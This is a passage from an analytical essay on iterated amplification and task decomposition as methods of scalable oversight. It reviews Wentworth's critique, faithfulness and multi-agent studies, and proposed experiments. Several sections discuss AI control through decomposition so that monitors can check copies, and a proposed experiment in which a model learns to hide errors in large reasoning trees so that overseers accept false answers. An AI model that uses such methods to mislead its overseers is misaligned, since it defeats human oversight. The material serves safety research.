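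Larger pieces would greatly reduce the number of handoffs. The ten-level transit tree contained about 1.4 million ten-minute pieces, and the same labour would fit into about 29,000 eight-hour pieces. But each piece would take 48 times as much of the overseer's time. The 2018 experiments called their decomposing program at least 6,000 times. A person doing that work would need at least 1,000 hours in ten-minute sessions, or 48,000 hours in eight-hour sessions, which is about 24 years of full-time work. A large laboratory could afford this. The loss of oversight is a more serious problem, because a full day's work is much harder to check than a paragraph.

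Models have also made large trees far cheaper to run. Ought needed a person at every node, whereas Anthropic's automated researchers have worked on single problems for days. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. It gave each step to fresh model calls, which voted on the move. Like the toy problems of 2018, the puzzle has a known procedure, so this success shows that models can carry out an enormous decomposition, but not that anyone can design one for a problem with no known procedure.

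The boldest argument for revival is that each generation of models can supervise the next. In an online debate about how hard alignment is, one participant compared this to mathematical induction and said that the sandwiching result had confirmed the inductive step. Another gave an example of how small the gap between generations might be. Suppose an older model completes four-hour tasks half the time and a newer one completes eight-hour tasks half the time. If somebody splits an eight-hour task into two independent halves, the older model has a 25 percent chance of completing both, compared with the newer model's 50 percent chance of completing the whole task.

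An Anthropic researcher replied that such a split is not always possible, and that the task here is overseeing a system smarter than oneself. The company still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems directly. Sandwiching is also weak evidence for the inductive step, because people answered questions with the help of an unreliable model but nobody trained a new model on their answers. The experiment therefore could not show whether anything carries over from one generation of models to the next.

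### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that hard problems generally do not split into separable parts. He called his essay a rant and warned that it gave his intuitions rather than his considered judgement. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that real bureaucracies perform badly even though most bureaucrats are trying to help, because coordination and clean divisions between jobs are scarce. He was responding to supporters who expect HCH to work better than real bureaucracies because everyone in it is trying to help.

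One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner knows what the contract should achieve but knows no law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expected an owner with legal expertise to write a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. For centuries people have had good commercial reasons to close this gap, but he knew of no general method for doing so.

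An engineer in the discussion said that ten people can design a more complicated device than one person can, but they have to keep explaining their parts to each other until they all understand much of the whole. For example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, which somebody who sees only the question about the laser is unlikely to think of. In the engineer's experience, replacing the ten with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

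Wentworth accepted that some work splits well, such as work on a production line. His objection was that an alignment method has to split nearly every subproblem it meets, and a single failure may spoil the result. The three-level transit tree splits 21 questions. If each split has a 95 percent chance of keeping everything important, the chance that all of them do is

0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34

This calculation assumes that every bad split makes the final answer wrong and that nobody notices and repairs it, so it overstates the chance of failure for any tree with some redundancy.

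Several people replied that the comparison with companies is unfair, because economists usually attribute organisations' inefficiency to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one well-meaning person would not have. Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is finding out who knows what and which contributions helped. He had seen many coordination problems at start-ups of about 20 people who wanted the same thing. Another participant described a shared house whose members trusted each other completely but spent hours each week negotiating rules about Covid. They saved most of that time once they put a price on the risk each person took.

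Wentworth found another reply more convincing. A company has to teach its working methods to every employee, but a tree that uses one model throughout can use an elaborate protocol everywhere once somebody has worked it out. He said that if the case for amplification rests on this advantage, the proposals should make the advantage central, and somebody should test it on people.

Others pointed out that companies achieve things no individual could. Wentworth replied that this doesn't answer his objection, because employees can each do a large share of a project, which factored cognition doesn't allow. He also worried that in a very large tree, the most persuasive answers would get furthest towards the top, whether or not they were true. He was more hopeful about a version whose participants could run experiments.

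His argument is strongest for design work, where solving one part changes what the other parts need to do, and much weaker for tasks such as reviewing 100 separate studies. Iterated amplification also allows more communication than a rigid bureaucracy, because the overseer reads each answer before choosing the next subquestion. If the person working on the laser reports that no laser will be good enough, the overseer can ask about the algorithm next. This works only if the report contains what the overseer needs to connect the two problems.

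### Limits that better models do not remove

Better models would not automatically remove the theoretical limits on amplification. Obfuscated arguments can hide a fatal error in a tree too large to check, and inaccessible information may never appear in the tree. Cheap models can check much larger trees than people can, but more capable systems can also produce larger trees, and training can give them more knowledge that nobody can trace step by step. Whether the limits matter in practice depends on whether the capacity to check grows faster than the trees and the untraceable knowledge.

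Thinking also cannot replace evidence. In an online exchange about why companies had turned to reinforcement learning with checkable answers instead of amplification, one participant gave the example of weather forecasting, where small measurement errors grow until further reasoning is useless. Making another observation often takes far less effort than thinking for longer. This limits HCH in its pure form, where people only think and consult each other. A practical version could include subquestions that a model answers by searching the web or running an experiment.

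Opponents of revival can also argue that decomposing tasks takes extra work and loses information between the pieces. Developers can already train a model end to end on people's verdicts about its finished work, and can give those people an AI critic, so decomposition has to produce better answers or noticeably better oversight to be worthwhile. Systems that split questions among model calls provide some evidence on both answer quality and oversight.

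### More faithful reasoning, fewer right answers

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason before answering. The model had the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, it wrote out its reasoning in one piece. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote subquestions and their answers, also in one piece. In factored decomposition, it answered the subquestions in separate calls that did not include the original question, then used those answers to choose an option in a final call.

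The researchers then tested whether the written reasoning determined the answer. They inserted mistakes into it and measured how often the answer changed. They also added misleading features to the prompt, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and measured the change in accuracy.

| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after mistakes in the reasoning | Change in accuracy with misleading prompts |
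|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition answered about 50 fewer questions correctly than chain of thought, but its answers depended much more on the visible steps and much less on misleading suggestions. Writing the subquestions in one piece did not protect against the suggestions, so the benefit came from keeping the calls separate, which let the model answer subquestions without the user's wrong suggestion in the prompt.

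This is the best direct evidence that decomposition can make a model's reasoning easier to trust. However, an answer can follow faithfully from false steps, and the study did not test whether people could find them. A single call could also answer the questions well, so decomposition had little room to improve accuracy. The 4.2-point loss is therefore the effect of separation on questions that did not need it.

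Aaron Sandoval ran into the same limitation while testing decomposition as a form of AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm. The method gives isolated subproblems to separate copies of a model, so that a monitor can check each one more easily and the copies cannot coordinate an attack. *Task Decomposition for AI Control* (Sandoval, 2025) reported that, in initial experiments, models completed fewer of the simple programming problems in the APPS collection when the problems were decomposed. Sandoval expected decomposition to be more valuable on complex tasks and called for harder tests. His prediction is reasonable, but these results don't support it.

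### When splitting work among models helps

The main question in newer research is whether a team of AI agents, each with its own context, does better than one agent that sees everything. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of separate contexts by giving a single agent and a team the same sequence of subtasks. The single agent kept its full record of earlier work, while each worker in the team received only a short message from the previous worker. The table gives the team's advantage in percentage points.

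| Task | What the next worker needs to know | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores in a simulated home | Where an object is | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Broad web searches | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans: common-sense checks | Little about other stages | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Details of products already seen | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
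| Office tasks | Exact results of earlier steps | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans: hard constraints | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Separation helped when a short message could contain everything the next worker needed. The benefit was usually smallest for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the three models, and on travel plans that had to satisfy constraints across the whole trip, separation made it much worse. Yu and colleagues express the trade-off as

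gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ

Here H(M | m) is the amount of information in the earlier record M that the message m leaves out, and Δ is how much the next worker loses without it. The weight β is larger for more capable models, which are less distracted by a long record and make better use of its details.

The formula organises the results well, but nobody measured β, and the researchers judged for themselves how much information each task required. Three models from different families are also weak evidence of a trend. Still, even on the household chores, the strongest model did no better as a team than as an ordinary single agent with no imposed plan. The single agent succeeded 90.3 percent of the time and the team 89.5 percent. This supports Wentworth's view that capable workers lose something when they cannot see the whole problem.

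All these tasks fit comfortably into one agent's context, and iterated amplification was meant for tasks that do not. Anchan and Sen asked how long a task has to be before splitting it pays. In their model, each step adds *k* tokens to a single agent's record, and each extra token raises the cost of failure by a small amount λ. They measure that cost as the negative logarithm of a step's chance of success, so the costs of successive steps add up. Handing over to a new agent costs *h* and requires a note of *s* tokens. If each agent does one step, splitting wins when the number of steps L satisfies

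L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

In their illustration, h is 0.02, λ is 0.000005, s is 300 and k is 400. The right-hand side is then 21.5, so splitting does better on tasks of 22 steps or more. If a better model were half as sensitive to a long record, splitting would do better from 42 steps. Better models therefore raise the threshold but don't remove it, unless a long record stops causing errors altogether.

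Anchan and Sen tested the model on a ledger in which some entries cancel or reverse earlier ones, identifying them only by number. A 20-billion-parameter language model either processed the whole ledger alone or worked as a relay, passing a note to a fresh copy after every five entries. From separate measurements, they predicted that the relay would begin to succeed more often than the single agent at ten entries. It did succeed more often at 20, 50 and 100 entries, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. They did not test ledgers short enough to find where the relay's advantage begins. The relay generated twice as much text as the single agent at 20 entries, but almost the same amount at 100.

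A ledger is easy to divide into parts, but other tasks are harder to divide well. Anchan and Sen discuss an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues of a task that buries investors' transactions in long price tables. A decomposition designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost about 16 percent more. Automated systems for organising agents raised the score by at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much. The experts' decomposition barely helped GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it could not do the individual pieces reliably. Good decompositions clearly exist for some hard tasks, but so far experts have had to supply them, and Ought's participants did not learn to do this through practice alone.

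*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly finds that teams which improve steadily on fixed questions behave differently on tasks that require sustained interaction, where coordination overhead and the spread of errors dominate. A single agent can also keep some benefits of specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent choosing from a library of skills performs about as well as a team, with far less text and delay. The agent chooses less well when the library is large and the skills are easy to confuse, but sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps.

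None of these studies trained a model on the results of decomposition. They compare ways of running already trained models, most of them trained end to end, so they test the amplification step but not the repeated cycle of amplification and training.

### Decomposition as one part of oversight

A more modest position is that overseers should split a judgement where it splits naturally and use other methods for the rest. Jain and colleagues did this for fact-checking with an AI system that divided a sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence on each and then rated the whole sentence. On its own, the system rated 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people who could see its evidence rated the 280 sentences it was least sure about, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. The evidence stopped helping once the raters had improved with practice, but passing uncertain sentences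 to people still raised accuracy.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the expertise instead of the reasoning. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem is not the heart. The method sends each multiple-choice question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the option in their own field is correct. If there are K options and the AI system avoids a ruled-out option a fraction q of the time, its estimated accuracy is

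A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and q equal to 0.9, the estimate is 70 percent. At that accuracy, an equally precise estimate takes nearly four times as many labels when labelers rule out options as when they give the correct answer. The method doesn't need a tree or anyone who understands the whole question, but each option has to belong to one specialist's field.

Adding decomposition to an oversight system does not always improve it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a model split each judgement into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. The 3,957 test items included possible deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time without help and 64.5 percent with it, but on items that the model got wrong, their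 accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent with help. The study did not establish that the assistance caused these differences, but the pattern would be expected if people mostly accepted the model's work. On one set of factual questions, the model filled in 96 percent of the subtasks.

An overseer contributes most when the model is wrong, so this method is a worse safety check despite the two-point gain. The model chose the subtasks and also answered most of them, whereas in Christiano's scheme a person chose the subquestions. The result is evidence against having the model do both, but it is weaker evidence about trained people who choose their own questions.

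### Experiments that could decide the matter

This evidence supports testing iterated amplification more than restarting the whole programme. Much of the disagreement depends on whether hard, realistic questions split well enough for deeper trees to help. Researchers could train people for several months to split questions in engineering, contract law and science, with current models answering the pieces. They could then compare trees one and three levels deep with a single model given the same computing budget. About 350 questions for each method would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 percent. By comparison, Ought's film-review study had 49 full trees.

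In a further condition, experts who already know the answers would design the splits. If accuracy rises with depth and the deeper trees beat the single model, that would count strongly against Wentworth's argument in those fields. If even the experts' splits do worse than the single model, his argument would stand. If only the experts' splits help, the obstacle is finding good splits, and a model might learn to do that from examples. This test needs no new training of large models, and a clear failure would leave little reason to run more expensive tests.

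A test of the dispute about hidden errors needs a model that tries to exploit them. It would learn to produce trees of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps that lead an overseer to accept a false answer, while other models check every step. Supporters would be right to discount the problem if overseers accept few false answers and most true ones at every size. If false answers get through more often as the trees grow, or if overseers can stop them only by rejecting most true ones, better models have not removed the limit.

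Researchers could test how much of a model's knowledge a tree of subquestions misses by inventing a set of chemicals and training a model to predict which ones kill fish. They would know which organ each chemical damages but keep that out of the training data. They would then use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to check whether the model had learned to represent the organ anyway. A person would also try to identify the organ by asking many copies of the model subquestions. If the person does nearly as well as the probe, inaccessible information is less of an obstacle than Christiano feared. If the probe is usually right but the person does no better than chance, the tree has missed information that the model represents.

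Testing the claim that each generation can supervise the next requires running the loop itself, which would also show how much computation and human time it takes. Researchers would start with a small model that has a known fault, such as favouring one company's products, and run at least five rounds with human judgement as the only standard, keeping the correct answers hidden from training. For comparison, they would train another copy end to end on people's verdicts about finished answers, using the same amount of computation and human time. Small losses in each round would compound. If each round preserves 99 percent of the behaviour people want and nothing restores the rest, about 90 percent is left after the eleven rounds of the transit tree. At 95 percent per round, about 57 percent is left.

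The case for reviving iterated amplification would be strong if hidden accuracy rose in every round, the fault faded, and the final model was nearly as capable as the end-to-end model while making fewer mistakes that its overseers missed. Developers would have no practical reason to revive it if accuracy stalled after two rounds, the fault spread, or the end-to-end model did as well on both ability and missed mistakes.
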